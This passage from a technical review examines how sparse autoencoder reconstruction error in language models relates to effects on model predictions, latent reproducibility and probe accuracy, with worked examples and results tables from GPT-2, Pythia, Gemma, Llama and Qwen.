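A sparse sum may be the wrong description for part of the activation. Sun and colleagues found evidence that activations use some directions on a large share of tokens. They took an SAE for layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B and removed from the activations the directions of all its dense latents, meaning those active on more than 10% of tokens. A new SAE trained on what remained learned far fewer dense latents. Removing the directions of an equal number of less active latents did not have this effect, so the dense latents seem to reflect the activations themselves rather than a quirk of training.

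Some of these latents track a token's position in the sentence or paragraph, and others affect how uncertain the model's prediction is. The SAE learned them, so they are not part of its error. But each one is active on many tokens, and the SAE can activate only a few latents per token. An SAE may therefore do better to leave out dense directions with little variance, and the error would then be linear, as in the first toy case.

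Sparsity penalties also tend to suppress components that are spread over many directions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) proves a version of this for an idealized decoder with an L1 penalty. Suppose the penalty subtracts 0.1 from every latent's value. A component of length 1 along a single latent is reconstructed with length 0.9. If a component of the same length is spread equally over 100 perpendicular latents, each has a value of 0.1, and the penalty sets them all to zero.

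Unstructured components would also explain why error seems to approach a floor as SAEs grow. Gao and colleagues trained SAEs on random Gaussian data and on GPT-2 activations. According to Shi and colleagues, the error scaled with the number of latents to the power −0.04 on the random data and −0.26 on GPT-2, so each doubling reduced it by about 3% on the random data and 16% on GPT-2. If part of every activation resembles random data, adding latents will hardly reduce the error on that part.

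Curved structure is more likely to produce nonlinear error. Suppose activations lie evenly around a circle of radius 1, and an SAE has four latents, pointing up, down, left and right, but can use only one per token. It replaces each point with its projection onto the nearest latent. The FVU is 18%, and a linear map can predict only 18% of the error, so the other 82% is nonlinear. Yet the activations contain no noise, and the latents span the plane. With two active latents per token, the SAE could reconstruct every point exactly.

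*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) found that, in practice, SAEs split curved concepts across many latents. The study tested five SAE designs at layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, on concepts such as days, colors, years and temperature. A small group of latents would be enough to span each manifold, but the variance explained kept rising as the number of latents grew well past that size. Individual latents covered local patches of the manifold, and many patches overlapped.

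Bhalla and colleagues didn't split the error into linear and nonlinear parts, so it is unclear how much of the nonlinear error comes from manifolds. The circle example is consistent with the finding that nonlinear FVU falls as L0 increases, because more active latents can approximate each point more closely.

### Error that the SAE introduces

Engels and colleagues propose that the linear error consists mostly of missed latents and dense structure, and the nonlinear error mostly of mistakes the SAE makes with latents it has learned. This assumes that a linear map can't predict the SAE's mistakes, but it can predict one of them, shrinkage.

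They checked the proposal on synthetic activations made from an SAE's own reconstructions, so that they knew every latent. They removed some latents from the SAE to imitate missed latents. They added random noise to the activations to imitate dense structure, and to the SAE's output to imitate its mistakes. Their estimate of the dense component correlated at 0.98 with the amount of noise in the activations, and their estimate of the SAE's mistakes correlated at 0.90 with the amount of noise in its output.

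The proposal failed a second check, which used 100,000 random directions in a space of 4,000 dimensions. The simulated SAE left out some directions but made no other errors, so under the proposal there should have been no nonlinear error. But the linear map could not recover everything that was missing, and it did worst when an intermediate share of the directions was missing. The result shows that missed latents can end up in the nonlinear error when they overlap with others, though Engels and colleagues note that random directions are a poor model of real activations.

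Results for the medical SAEs also suggest that nonlinear error is not a fixed property of the language model. O'Neill and colleagues report that the medical SAEs had a higher nonlinear FVU than the *Gemma Scope* SAEs, despite having smaller total error. If both sets were scored on the same text, the difference must come from the SAEs.

A more direct way to find missed latents is to look for repeated directions in the error. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) does this in a toy model where SAEs reliably learn only some of the true directions. Subtracting the learned directions from selected activations leaves vectors that cluster around the missing ones. If the learned directions are known perfectly and there is no other error, these vectors match the missing directions exactly. In a real model, dense structure and the SAE's mistakes would blur the clusters.

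## Errors of equal size with unequal effects on the model

Squared error counts every direction equally, but a model's later layers are much more sensitive to some directions than to others. Two reconstructions can therefore be equally far from the original activation but have very different effects on the model's predictions.

### A second-order expansion of the loss

Let L(x) be the model's cross-entropy loss as a function of one activation, with everything else fixed. An SAE replaces x with x̂ = x − e, where e is the error vector. If the error is small, then

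L(x − e) − L(x) ≈ −g·e + ½ eᵀHe.

The gradient g points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. H is the d × d matrix of the loss's second derivatives, which describes how the loss curves. For an error of length ε in the direction u, the change in loss is approximately

−ε (g·u) + ½ ε² h(u),

where h(u) = uᵀHu is the curvature along u.

Errors of the same length can have different gradient and curvature terms. The gradient term is zero if the error is perpendicular to g and largest if the two are parallel. It raises the loss on some tokens and lowers it on others, so it mostly averages out across tokens unless the SAE's errors tend to align with the gradient. The curvature term doesn't cancel as long as the loss curves upward, and it is large in directions where the loss curves steeply.

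Many experiments measure KL divergence instead of loss. KL divergence compares the model's probabilities for every possible next token before and after the replacement, and it is zero only if none of them change. Since it can't be negative, its gradient at the original activation is zero and only the curvature term remains. With a suitable choice of perpendicular directions u₁, …, u_d,

KL ≈ ½ (λ₁(u₁·e)² + … + λ_d(u_d·e)²),

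where λᵢ is the sensitivity of the predictions along uᵢ. If the sensitivities were the same on every token, the average KL would be half of λ₁E₁ + … + λ_dE_d, where Eᵢ is the mean squared error along uᵢ. The MSE is the same sum without the sensitivities.

Suppose the sensitivity is 0.2 in five of 100 directions and 0.002 in the other 95. An error of length 1 causes a KL divergence of 0.1 if it lies within the five sensitive directions and 0.001 if it lies within the others. An error in a random direction causes about 0.006 on average, because only a twentieth of its squared length falls in the sensitive directions.

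The directions with the most variance are not necessarily the most sensitive. Suppose activations have a variance of 50 along a direction with a sensitivity of 0.001, and a variance of 1 along a direction with a sensitivity of 0.2. An SAE that misses only the second direction explains 98% of the variance and causes a KL divergence of 0.1. An SAE that misses only the first explains 2% of the variance and causes a KL divergence of 0.025. Training on squared error favors the first SAE, even though it causes four times the KL divergence. GPT-2 has a milder mismatch of this kind, since its second principal component affects the loss far more than its share of the variance would suggest.

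The expansion is reliable only for small errors. In a 2024 interim report for Apollo Research, Heimersheim and Jake Mendel gradually rotated activations from an early layer of GPT-2 toward random ones. The KL divergence barely changed until the angle reached about 40 degrees. When they started from artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones, the divergence rose immediately. A later post, *Activation Plateaus*, similarly describes how the output changes little for most of the way from one text's activation to another's, then suddenly. A quadratic curve is also flat at the start, but it can't produce a sudden jump. An error just large enough to leave the plateau could therefore do much more damage than the expansion predicts.

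### SAE errors compared with random errors

In early 2024, Wes Gurnee tested whether SAE errors do more damage than random errors of the same length. He used public SAEs for GPT-2's residual stream and 2 million tokens of text in 128-token passages. He replaced each activation either with its reconstruction or with a random point at the same distance from the original. Depending on the layer, the reconstructions caused 2.2 to 4.5 times as much KL divergence as the random points. Shrinkage did not explain the gap. For SAEs on attention outputs, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7.

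One possible explanation was that SAE errors at different positions reinforce one another, while independent random errors do not. Gurnee checked this by replacing only the 32nd token's activation in each passage. At that token, the reconstruction still caused more than twice as much KL divergence as the random point. The same was true at the next token, except in the last layer.

Individual tokens varied widely around this average. At layer 6, Gurnee compared individual tokens' reconstructions with 500 random points at the same distance from the original activation. Many reconstructions did about as much damage as a typical random point, and many others did far more. Tokens with a large gap between the two kinds of damage at one layer tended to have a large gap at other layers too. But the gap was not correlated with how common a token was, even though SAEs tend to reconstruct common tokens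 more accurately.

Gurnee called the errors pathological and suggested that reducing reconstruction error further might not make SAEs more faithful to the model. However, his random points were equally likely to lie in any direction, while real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Heimersheim and Mendel found that moving an activation in a uniformly random direction changed GPT-2's output much less than moving it toward a random vector with a realistic covariance. They concluded that uniformly random directions are a poor baseline, though they didn't test SAE errors.

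*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) reran Gurnee's comparison with two better baselines. One took the direction of the error from the difference between two real activations from other texts, and the other from the difference between two random vectors with the same covariance as real activations. Neither used the activation being tested. Heimersheim and Mendel's experiments had moved the tested activation toward another one, which also removes part of the original and so does extra damage. Heimersheim later wrote that this flaw might largely explain their finding that GPT-2 is especially sensitive to directions toward real activations.

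Lee and Heimersheim confirmed that SAE errors change the model's output much more than uniformly random errors do. Most of this gap disappeared when they compared SAE errors with the new baselines. At layer 6, SAEs with a range of L0 values caused nearly the same KL divergence as the covariance-matched errors. The match was less consistent at other layers, and they do not explain the differences between layers.

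The expansion suggests why the choice of baseline matters so much. A uniformly random error gives every direction's sensitivity equal weight on average. The difference between two activations tends to be larger in directions where activations vary more, so it gives those directions' sensitivities more weight. SAE errors seem to be distributed over sensitive and insensitive directions in roughly the same way as ordinary differences between activations, so they don't seem unusually harmful for their size.

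Gurnee's result therefore still shows that MSE can mislead, because two errors of the same length can differ severalfold in their average effect on the model. It is no longer evidence of a problem specific to SAEs. The variation in effect across tokens remains unexplained, because Lee and Heimersheim mainly compared averages. An SAE could match the new baseline on average and still do far more damage than the baseline on some tokens.

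### SAEs trained on the model's output

One alternative to training an SAE on squared error is to train it directly on how much its reconstruction changes the model's predictions. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) did this with GPT-2 in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*. An end-to-end SAE passes its reconstruction through the rest of the model, whose weights stay fixed. Its training loss is the KL divergence between the resulting predictions and the original ones, plus an L1 penalty for sparsity. The loss has no term for how close the reconstruction is to the original activation.

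Braun and colleagues also trained a version with an extra term for squared error at all later layers. They compared both with standard SAEs on the residual stream near the middle of GPT-2, choosing one of each type with a similar effect on the model's loss:

| Training objective | L0 | Latents in use | Rise in model loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error at the same layer | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
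| Model output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Model output and later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The end-to-end SAE needed only 40% as many active latents as the standard one to have the same effect on the loss. But its reconstructions were much further from the original activations, as were the model's activations at every later layer. This is consistent with the expansion, because an error in a direction with low sensitivity has almost no effect on the loss.

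Matching the output therefore doesn't show that an SAE preserves the model's computation. Braun and colleagues warn that the later layers might process the reconstruction differently and still produce the same predictions. The version with the extra term is meant to prevent this, and its squared error in the last few layers was nearly the same as the standard SAE's. Its error was still larger than the standard SAE's at the layer where it was inserted, so some of what a standard SAE reconstructs there must matter little to the later layers.

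Lee and Heimersheim added a single inactive latent's direction to GPT-2's activations and found that latents from end-to-end SAEs affected the output no more than those from standard SAEs. They also extended each SAE's error vector beyond its actual length. For end-to-end SAEs, the KL divergence stayed low up to a length of about 50 and then rose sharply. The errors of these SAEs apparently lie in directions that have little effect on the output until the error exceeds that length.

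### Splice cost

A simpler way to measure damage is to train an SAE as usual, replace the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions, and measure the rise in cross-entropy loss, called the splice cost. Delisle and Tan measured it for their standard SAEs and for SAEs with PC1 bypass, which handles PC1 separately. The last column gives the reduction in content FVU for comparison.

| Model | Standard splice cost | Bypass splice cost | Reduction in splice cost | Reduction in content FVU |
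|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.081 | 0.074 | 8.3% | 2.2% |
| Pythia-70M | 0.176 | 0.175 | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.159 | 0.147 | 7.8% | 1.4% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.108 | 0.097 | 10.4% | 1.6% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.238 | 0.213 | 10.6% | 1.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.089 | 0.086 | 3.2% | 4.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.115 | 0.065 | 43.8% | 33.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.089 | 0.084 | 4.7% | 1.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.080 | 0.078 | 2.8% | 0.8% |

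Replacing Qwen's activations with the SAE's reconstruction increased its loss by 44% less with bypass than with the standard SAE. The typical probability that Qwen gave to the correct next token was 11% lower with the standard SAE than without an SAE, and 6% lower with bypass.

In seven of the nine models, splice cost fell by a larger percentage than content FVU, so the errors that bypass removed must have been more damaging than average for their size. Errors on high-norm tokens are good candidates, because many attention heads rely on these tokens. Bypass reduced the squared error outside PC1 by 57% on high-norm tokens and 2% on ordinary ones in GPT-2, and by 61% and 1% in Pythia-1.4B. The splice costs come from one training run and about 18,000 predictions per model, so some of the smaller differences may be noise.

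Neither content FVU nor total FVU predicts splice cost well across models. Pythia-70M has the lowest content FVU of the nine models but the second-highest splice cost, and Gemma-2-9B has the highest total FVU but the lowest splice cost. Even within one model, whitening can slightly lower content FVU while slightly raising the loss.

The increase in cross-entropy from splicing in the reconstruction also misses some changes to the model's predictions, because cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the token that actually came next. If the reconstruction changes the other tokens' probabilities but not that one, the loss stays the same. KL divergence detects these changes, although some of them may be noise that an SAE doesn't need to reproduce.

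### How loss recovered can flatter an SAE

Many papers convert splice cost into a percentage called loss recovered:

loss recovered = 1 − (splice cost) / (rise in loss when the activations are set to zero).

A score of 100% means the SAE does no damage, and 0% means it does as much damage as deleting the activations. Deleting the whole residual stream in the middle of a model destroys nearly everything the model has computed, so the denominator is very large and almost any SAE gets a high score.

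Loss recovered can be misleading, as Pythia-6.9B shows. The model's loss on Delisle and Tan's text is 2.97, and splicing in the SAE raises it by 0.238. If zeroing the activations left the model guessing uniformly among about 50,000 tokens, its loss would be 10.8 and loss recovered would be 97%. But with the SAE, the model's loss is 3.20, slightly worse than the 3.19 that Pythia-1.4B achieves on the same text without an SAE and with about a fifth as many parameters.

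The percentage also depends on how the activations are deleted for the baseline. If a different method raised the loss only to 7, the same SAE would recover 94%. To work out how much splicing in the SAE's reconstruction raises the loss, a reader needs the percentage, the model's original loss and its loss with the activations deleted.

The increase in loss from replacing a model's activations with an SAE's reconstruction is easier to interpret when compared with the losses of weaker models. When Gao and colleagues inserted their SAE with 16 million latents, GPT-4's loss rose to that of a model trained with about 10% of the compute. This comparison covers one SAE at one layer. Following a computation through several layers requires several SAEs, and their errors can accumulate.

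### Whether the latents are right

An SAE's latents can be wrong even if its error is low and splicing in its reconstruction raises the model's loss only a little, because different sets of directions can produce similar sums. In the synthetic-data test from *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the 3,200 true directions. The fourth, TopK, recovered more. When every direction was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK, a related design, recovered only three of the 3,200 even though it explained about 67% of the variance.

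A real language model has no known true directions, so the study compared ordinary SAEs with SAEs whose directions were partly or entirely random. One baseline fixed the decoder's directions at random values. Another let them move during training but kept each at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. A third fixed the encoder instead of the decoder. The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160 in the middle of Gemma-2-2B. Probing accuracy is how accurately the best single latent recognizes a concept. The editing score measures whether changing latents can alter one fact about a subject without altering others.

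| SAE | Variance explained | Probing accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85.2% | 72.1% | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near random | 78.5% | 65.9% | 0.73 |
| Decoder fixed at random | 57.0% | 69.2% | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 47.5% | 63.8% | 0.64 |

*Sanity Checks* argues from such results that good scores don't certify meaningful latents. The strongest evidence is that the SAE whose decoder stays near random directions explains almost as much variance as the fully trained one. But the limit on the decoder's movement is loose. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 with any chosen direction perpendicular to that starting point. Random directions in this space typically have a cosine of about 0.02 with each other, so these latents could still have moved far enough to learn something meaningful.

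The SAEs with fully fixed components explained much less variance. Variance explained distinguished trained SAEs from the baselines better than the other tests did. The difference was statistically significant in all 30 comparisons, compared with 21 for probing and 20 for editing. A poor reconstruction score is therefore useful evidence against an SAE, though a good score is weak evidence that its latents are right.

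### Reproducibility across training runs

If latents reflect real structure in the model, SAEs trained from different random starting points should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that only about 30% of latents recurred between runs on Llama-3-8B. Delisle and Tan used a looser criterion, counting a latent as shared if another run had one with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In the five models that PC1 affects most, 47 to 63% of all latents were shared, but only 5 to 11% of the 50 latents whose deletion raised the model's loss most.

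Most of these important latents are the partly aligned ones that add up to PC1. Deleting one damages the model because the others' components outside PC1 no longer cancel. In the models where the top 50 had been less reproducible than other latents, 73 to 99.5% of them recurred with PC1 bypass.

Reconstruction error was a poor indicator of this problem in an experiment on GPT-2. Delisle and Tan added a small L1 penalty to the training loss of TopK SAEs, which favors latents that point closer to PC1. The share of the top 50 that recurred rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while content FVU was 13.9% with and without the penalty, and L0 fell only from 64.0 to 63.5. The penalty's strength needs to be chosen carefully, because the same nominal strength left almost no latents active in a separate set of GPT-2 runs.

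Braun and colleagues found that SAEs trained only on the model's output learned quite different latents from different starting points, while standard SAEs with an L1 penalty learned similar ones. Adding the squared error at later layers to the training loss made the output-trained SAEs' latents reproducible too.

Reconstruction also improves sooner than reproducibility during training. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that when compute is limited, reconstruction can appear to have converged while the decoders of different runs are barely more alike than random ones, with similarity within 1.5% of the value for random directions. Longer training made the decoders more similar.

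Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, varied the amount of training data instead and compared each SAE with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For Gemma-2-2B, SAEs trained on 5 million tokens recovered nearly as much of the model's loss as the reference, but only 2% of their latents closely matched one in the reference. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. Someone who stopped collecting data when the reconstruction score leveled off would have stopped much too early to get stable latents.

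Checking whether runs agree is useful because it doesn't require knowing the true directions. But agreement doesn't prove that the latents are correct, since every run could make the same mistake.

### The audit of SAEBench

Researchers could rely less on reconstruction if other tests measured the quality of latents well. Chanin audited the tests in SAEBench by rerunning them with different random seeds, tracking their scores during training, and applying some to synthetic data with known directions.

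Two tests, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation, did badly. The first deletes latents associated with a misleading cue and checks whether a biased classifier improves. The second deletes latents associated with one class and checks whether recognition of other classes remains intact. When these tests deleted 500 latents, scores got worse as SAEs trained for longer. On synthetic data, spurious correlation removal at its standard setting ranked a perfect SAE below 11 of 35 trained ones. Whitening made its largest gains on tests of this kind, so those gains are weaker evidence than its improvement in sparse probing.

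Sparse probing did better. Its scores on synthetic data rose with how closely the SAE's directions matched the true ones, with rank correlations between 0.48 and 0.87. But the scores did not separate good SAEs from very good ones well. With 16 latents per concept, accuracy on the simplest tasks was above 99% for almost every SAE, even though the average cosine similarity between learned and true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

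No test separated SAEs as clearly and consistently as MSE. Chanin trained four similar variants of one design, each from three random starting points. The variants differed by more than noise on only seven of 34 metrics, four of which measured reconstruction. The other three were a test of targeted editing and two settings of an expanded version of sparse probing, which uses 113 datasets instead of five. The expanded version was the most reliable alternative to MSE overall, but it showed only small differences between the variants.

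## Measuring error along chosen directions

Suppose a model's activations have a total variance of 100, and one direction u records whether the text is in French. The value along u averages +1 on French tokens and −1 on the rest, with a standard deviation of 0.25 around each average. If half the tokens are French, the variance along u is 1² + 0.25², or about 1.06. An SAE that reconstructs everything else perfectly but always outputs the mean along u explains 98.9% of the variance.

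A researcher could look for the concept by training a probe, a linear classifier that takes activations as input. On the original activations, a threshold at zero is four standard deviations from either average, so the probe classifies more than 99.99% of tokens correctly. On the reconstructions, every token has the same value along u, so the probe's accuracy falls to 50% if no other direction carries the concept.

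Rare concepts are even easier to lose. If only 1% of tokens were French, the variance along u would be 0.10, and an SAE that lost the direction would still explain 99.9% of the total variance. The directional FVU, which is the squared error along u divided by the variance along u, is 100% in both cases.

### Shrinkage and loss along one direction

A directional FVU between 0 and 100% can come from different failures. To tell them apart, take each token's original value p = u·(x − μ) and its reconstructed value q = u·(x̂ − μ), then compute

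slope = Cov(p, q) / Var(p)

correlation = Cov(p, q) / √(Var(p) Var(q)).

The slope is how much the reconstructed value rises, on average, when the original rises by one unit. The correlation is how well a straight line predicts one from the other. Here are both for the example where half the tokens are French, with the accuracy of a probe that keeps its threshold at zero:

| What the SAE does along u | Slope | Correlation | Directional FVU | Probe accuracy |
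|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves every value | 0.5 | 1 | 25% | over 99.99% |
| Adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 | 1 | 0.90 | 24% | 96% |
| Keeps the value on a random half of tokens, outputs the mean on the rest | 0.5 | 0.71 | 50% | 75% |
| Always outputs the mean | 0 | undefined | 100% | 50% |

Halving every value and adding noise give almost the same directional FVU, but only the noise lowers accuracy. A slope below 1 with a correlation near 1 indicates shrinkage, which a single rescaling can correct. A low correlation means the SAE has lost or scrambled information.

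An SAE that halves every value has the same slope as one that drops half of the values, but the two differ in relative reconstruction bias γ, the best number to divide the reconstructions by. Along one direction, γ is Var(q)/Cov(p, q) if the average error is zero. It equals 0.5 for the SAE that halves every value and 1 for the SAE that drops half of them, so rescaling can't improve the second SAE's reconstructions.

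A few high-norm tokens can produce a correlation near 1 along almost any direction that overlaps with PC1, so the slope and correlation are worth computing separately on ordinary tokens.

### Principal components by rank

Principal components can be found without labels. A researcher can find them on one set of text, then compute each component's directional FVU on another set and plot it against the component's rank. The variance-weighted average of these values is the total FVU. Components far down the ranking have so little variance that their ratios are noisy, so it helps to pool them in groups, such as ranks 65 to 128, and divide each group's total error by its total variance.

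If a reconstruction keeps only the first 65 components, the curve steps from 0% to 100%. SAEs have more gradual curves. According to Delisle and Tan, the components after the 65th hold 54% of the variance outside PC1 in GPT-2, and the SAE's total error outside PC1 is 14% of all the variance outside PC1. Even if all of this error were in the components after the 65th, their pooled FVU would be 26%. The same calculation gives an upper limit of 38% for Pythia-6.9B and 53% for Qwen-2.5-7B.

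The curve should rise with rank, because training on squared error rewards the SAE less for reconstructing directions with little variance. But a direction's rank is a poor predictor of how much the model depends on it. Deleting the second principal component, which did so much harm in GPT-2, raised the loss by 0.15 in Llama-3.1-8B, made almost no difference in Qwen, and lowered the loss by 0.09 in Gemma-2-9B.

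A concept can also be lost without visibly changing the curve. Suppose the French direction is spread equally over 100 principal components, each with a variance of roughly 1. Losing it raises each component's FVU by only about one percentage point, which is too little to stand out on the plot.

### Probe directions

A probe computes a score w·x + b and classifies the concept as present if the score is positive. A frozen probe applies the w and b learned from the original activations to the reconstructions, so it fails if the SAE moves the concept to a different direction or shifts the values past the threshold. A refitted probe learns new weights from the reconstructions, so it fails only if no linear classifier can recover the concept. If an SAE reconstructed the French and non-French averages as 2.2 and 0.2, a frozen probe would classify nearly every token as French, while a refitted probe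 would still be almost perfect. The model's later layers resemble the frozen probe, since their weights don't adapt to the SAE.

Both tests need the original probe's accuracy on the original activations as a baseline. An accuracy of 70% on reconstructions indicates a serious loss if the baseline was 99%, but not if it was 71%.

To measure error along a direction as well, a researcher has to choose between the probe's weight vector w and the difference between the average activations of the two classes. These can be far apart. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The concept adds 1 or −1 to the first, and unrelated noise n with a standard deviation of 2 adds the same amount to both:

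x = (±1 + n, n).

The class averages differ only in the first coordinate, but a threshold on that coordinate classifies 69% of examples correctly. A probe with weights (1, −1) cancels the noise and classifies every example correctly.

An SAE that reconstructs the first coordinate exactly and replaces the second with its mean has no error along the difference of averages, but it reduces the probe's accuracy from 100% to 69% because the probe can no longer subtract the noise. Another SAE might output (n, n), which keeps all the noise and loses the concept. Its directional FVU is 100% along the probe's weights but only 20% along the difference of averages, because the concept supplies one of the five units of variance there.

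When both classes have the same invertible covariance matrix Σ, the best weights are

w = Σ⁻¹(m₁ − m₀),

where m₁ and m₀ are the class averages. The inverse turns the weights away from directions in which the activations vary for other reasons. The weight vector is therefore the better choice for testing whether a concept is still readable. The difference of averages shows how activations move when the concept changes, so it suits experiments that edit the concept. With thousands of coordinates and limited labels, however, equally accurate probes can have quite different weights. Accuracy is then a more stable measure than error along any one weight vector.

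### Unembedding directions

A language model's unembedding matrix turns the normalized final activation into one score per vocabulary token. Each token has its own vector in this matrix, and its score is the inner product of that vector with the activation. The probability of token a divided by that of token b is e raised to the power of a's score minus b's score.

With RMSNorm, the gap is

gap(x) = u·x / RMS(x),

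where u is the difference between the two tokens' vectors after multiplying each coordinate by the normalization's learned weight. The error in the gap is gap(x̂) − gap(x). Both terms need their own normalization, because error in other directions changes the length.

For example, let x = (3, 4) and u = (1, 0). The RMS of x is 3.54, so the gap is 3/3.54, or 0.85. The reconstruction (3, 2) has no error along u, but its RMS is only 2.55, so the gap grows to 1.18 and the probability of a relative to b rises by 39%. The reconstruction (1.5, 2) has a large error along u, but the gap stays at 0.85 because the whole vector is half as long. LayerNorm also subtracts each vector's coordinate average before measuring its length.

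This calculation is exact only for an SAE on the final residual stream. At an earlier layer, u·e measures only the error's direct effect on the scores and omits its effect through the layers in between. To include that effect, a researcher has to insert the reconstruction, run the rest of the model and compare the gaps at the end.

The choice of tokens determines what the test can detect. For a sentence with a singular subject, the gap between "is" and "are" shows whether the reconstruction preserves the subject's number. A gap between two tokens that are both implausible in context reveals little about the model's predictions.

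### Variance and information

PC1 is the clearest case of a direction with high variance and little readable information. Delisle and Tan's text classifiers for GPT-2 were 80% accurate with or without PC1. On PC1 alone they were 38% accurate, worse than the 48% they reached on twenty latents chosen at random. In all eight models tested, removing PC1 changed the average accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points.

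The pattern also holds for properties other than a text's subject or sentiment. In GPT-2, a linear regression on the full activations explained 94% of the variance in the log frequency of the current token. Removing PC1 made no difference, and PC1 alone explained none of the variance.

The opposite case, a feature with little variance that the network relies on, is harder to demonstrate in a language model, because nobody has a full list of what the model computes. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) avoided this problem by training small networks on tasks they had designed, in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*. One network received 32 binary inputs and had to output two features. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The network learned both perfectly, and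 its final layer used a linear classifier to read both from the same activations.

In a follow-up, *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) found that the easy feature accounted for more than half of the variance of those activations and the hard one for about 5%. When they kept only the top two principal components, the network's accuracy was still perfect on the easy feature but at chance on the hard one. Accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until they kept at least four components.

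They also checked that the network used both features. Adding a multiple of the difference between a feature's average activations flipped the network's answer for that feature on every test item, without changing its answer for the other. The hard feature needed a smaller change to the activations.

Part of the imbalance comes from the order of learning, since training the network on the hard feature first narrowed the gap. Frequency also matters, as features present in 10% of examples had less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%. Transformers trained on short sequences showed similar biases, but the direction of the bias varied between networks. In some image networks, shape had more variance than color, even though the networks learned color first.

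Lampinen and colleagues point out that SAEs may neglect important features because squared error favors directions with high variance. They didn't train SAEs to check this, but in their example an SAE could lose the hard feature entirely and still explain about 95% of the variance.

### Probe accuracy on reconstructions

*Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) provides the most direct test on SAE reconstructions. It uses ridge regression, a linear regression that penalizes large weights. For a group of 128 tokens, each with a target value, one regression predicts the targets from the original activations and another from the reconstructions. The squared difference between their predictions, summed over a full set of perpendicular targets, measures how much the SAE distorts what refitted linear models can predict.

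Deshpande proves that two reconstructions can have the same MSE and L0 but preserve different information. In the proof's two-dimensional example, one reconstruction distorts only the first coordinate and the other distorts only the second.

The proof's companion result shows how differently the two measures treat variance. Consider a reconstruction that can keep only a fixed number of directions. Dropping a direction with variance v adds v to the MSE, but it adds

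(v / (v + λ))²

to the readout distortion, where λ is the strength of the ridge penalty. With λ = 0.1, dropping a direction with a variance of 100 costs 0.998 and dropping one with a variance of 1 costs 0.83. Once a direction has enough variance to be easy to read, more variance hardly adds to its value. The order of the directions stays the same unless the researcher gives some targets more weight than others.

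Deshpande then trained three pairs of SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and an L0 of about 31. One SAE in each pair used ordinary squared error, and the other added the readout distortion to its loss. The added term reduced distortion on new text by 10.6 to 11.4%, a difference that MSE could not have revealed. Reconstruction error was also marginally lower.

The new SAE was clearly better on 67 to 69% of random targets and clearly worse on 9 to 10%. When Deshpande inserted the reconstructions into GPT-2, the KL divergence on ordinary text was 1 to 3% lower with the new SAEs. But on sentences where the model must choose the correct one of two names, accuracy was 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points lower, and the error in the score gap between the names was larger. So making information easier to recover with a refitted probe doesn't guarantee that the model's fixed weights can use it.

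The 11% reduction in distortion was for random targets on 128 tokens, not concepts, so we can't infer from it how much a French probe would improve. The experiment also covers only one layer of one small model. In a synthetic test with a known set of important targets, giving those targets extra weight reduced their distortion by 25% with no apparent loss in reconstruction quality. This suggests that SAEs could preserve particular concepts if researchers can specify them in advance.

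Most other published tests apply probes to the latents' values instead of the reconstruction. These tests are easier to pass. Any score computed from the reconstruction is also a weighted sum of the latents' values,

w·x̂ = w·b + z₁(w·f₁) + … + zₘ(w·fₘ),

so a probe on all the latents can copy any probe on the reconstruction. The reverse is not true, because different combinations of latents can produce the same reconstruction.

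Such probes can score almost the same after reconstruction improves. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) fine-tuned an existing SAE for Pythia-160M into a design that reconstructs better. The average accuracy of probes on all the latents over eight tasks went from 93.69% to 93.71%. The original SAE may already have kept nearly everything these tasks need, in which case the tasks can't measure what better reconstruction adds.

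The score of a probe limited to a few latents depends on both whether the SAE kept the information and whether it concentrated that information in a few latents. In Qwen, Delisle and Tan's probes averaged 86.2% on the full activations and 82.0% on 100 latents. The missing information could be in the SAE's error or in the latents the probe wasn't allowed to use. Running the same probe on the reconstruction would separate these explanations.

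Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) show in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* why such tests also need baselines without an SAE. They tested probes on SAE latents in settings where data was scarce, classes were unbalanced, examples were mislabeled or test data was unlike the training data. Simple methods without SAEs gave similar results on related tasks where SAEs had looked promising, such as finding spurious correlations and detecting poor-quality datasets.

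### Choosing directions and interpreting failures

All of these tests except the one based on principal components depend on someone knowing what to look for. Probes can show that an SAE lost a concept they test for, but an SAE that passes every probe may still have lost concepts that no one tested. Even the 113 datasets in *SAEBench*'s expanded version of sparse probing, which is based on work by Kantamneni and colleagues, cover only a tiny share of what a language model represents.

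Testing more directions produces more false alarms. If an SAE had lost nothing and each of 113 tests had a 5% chance of failing by luck, about six would fail. Counting a test as failed only when its p-value is below 0.05/113 keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%, but makes small losses harder to detect. Repeating the failed tests on new text is often more practical.

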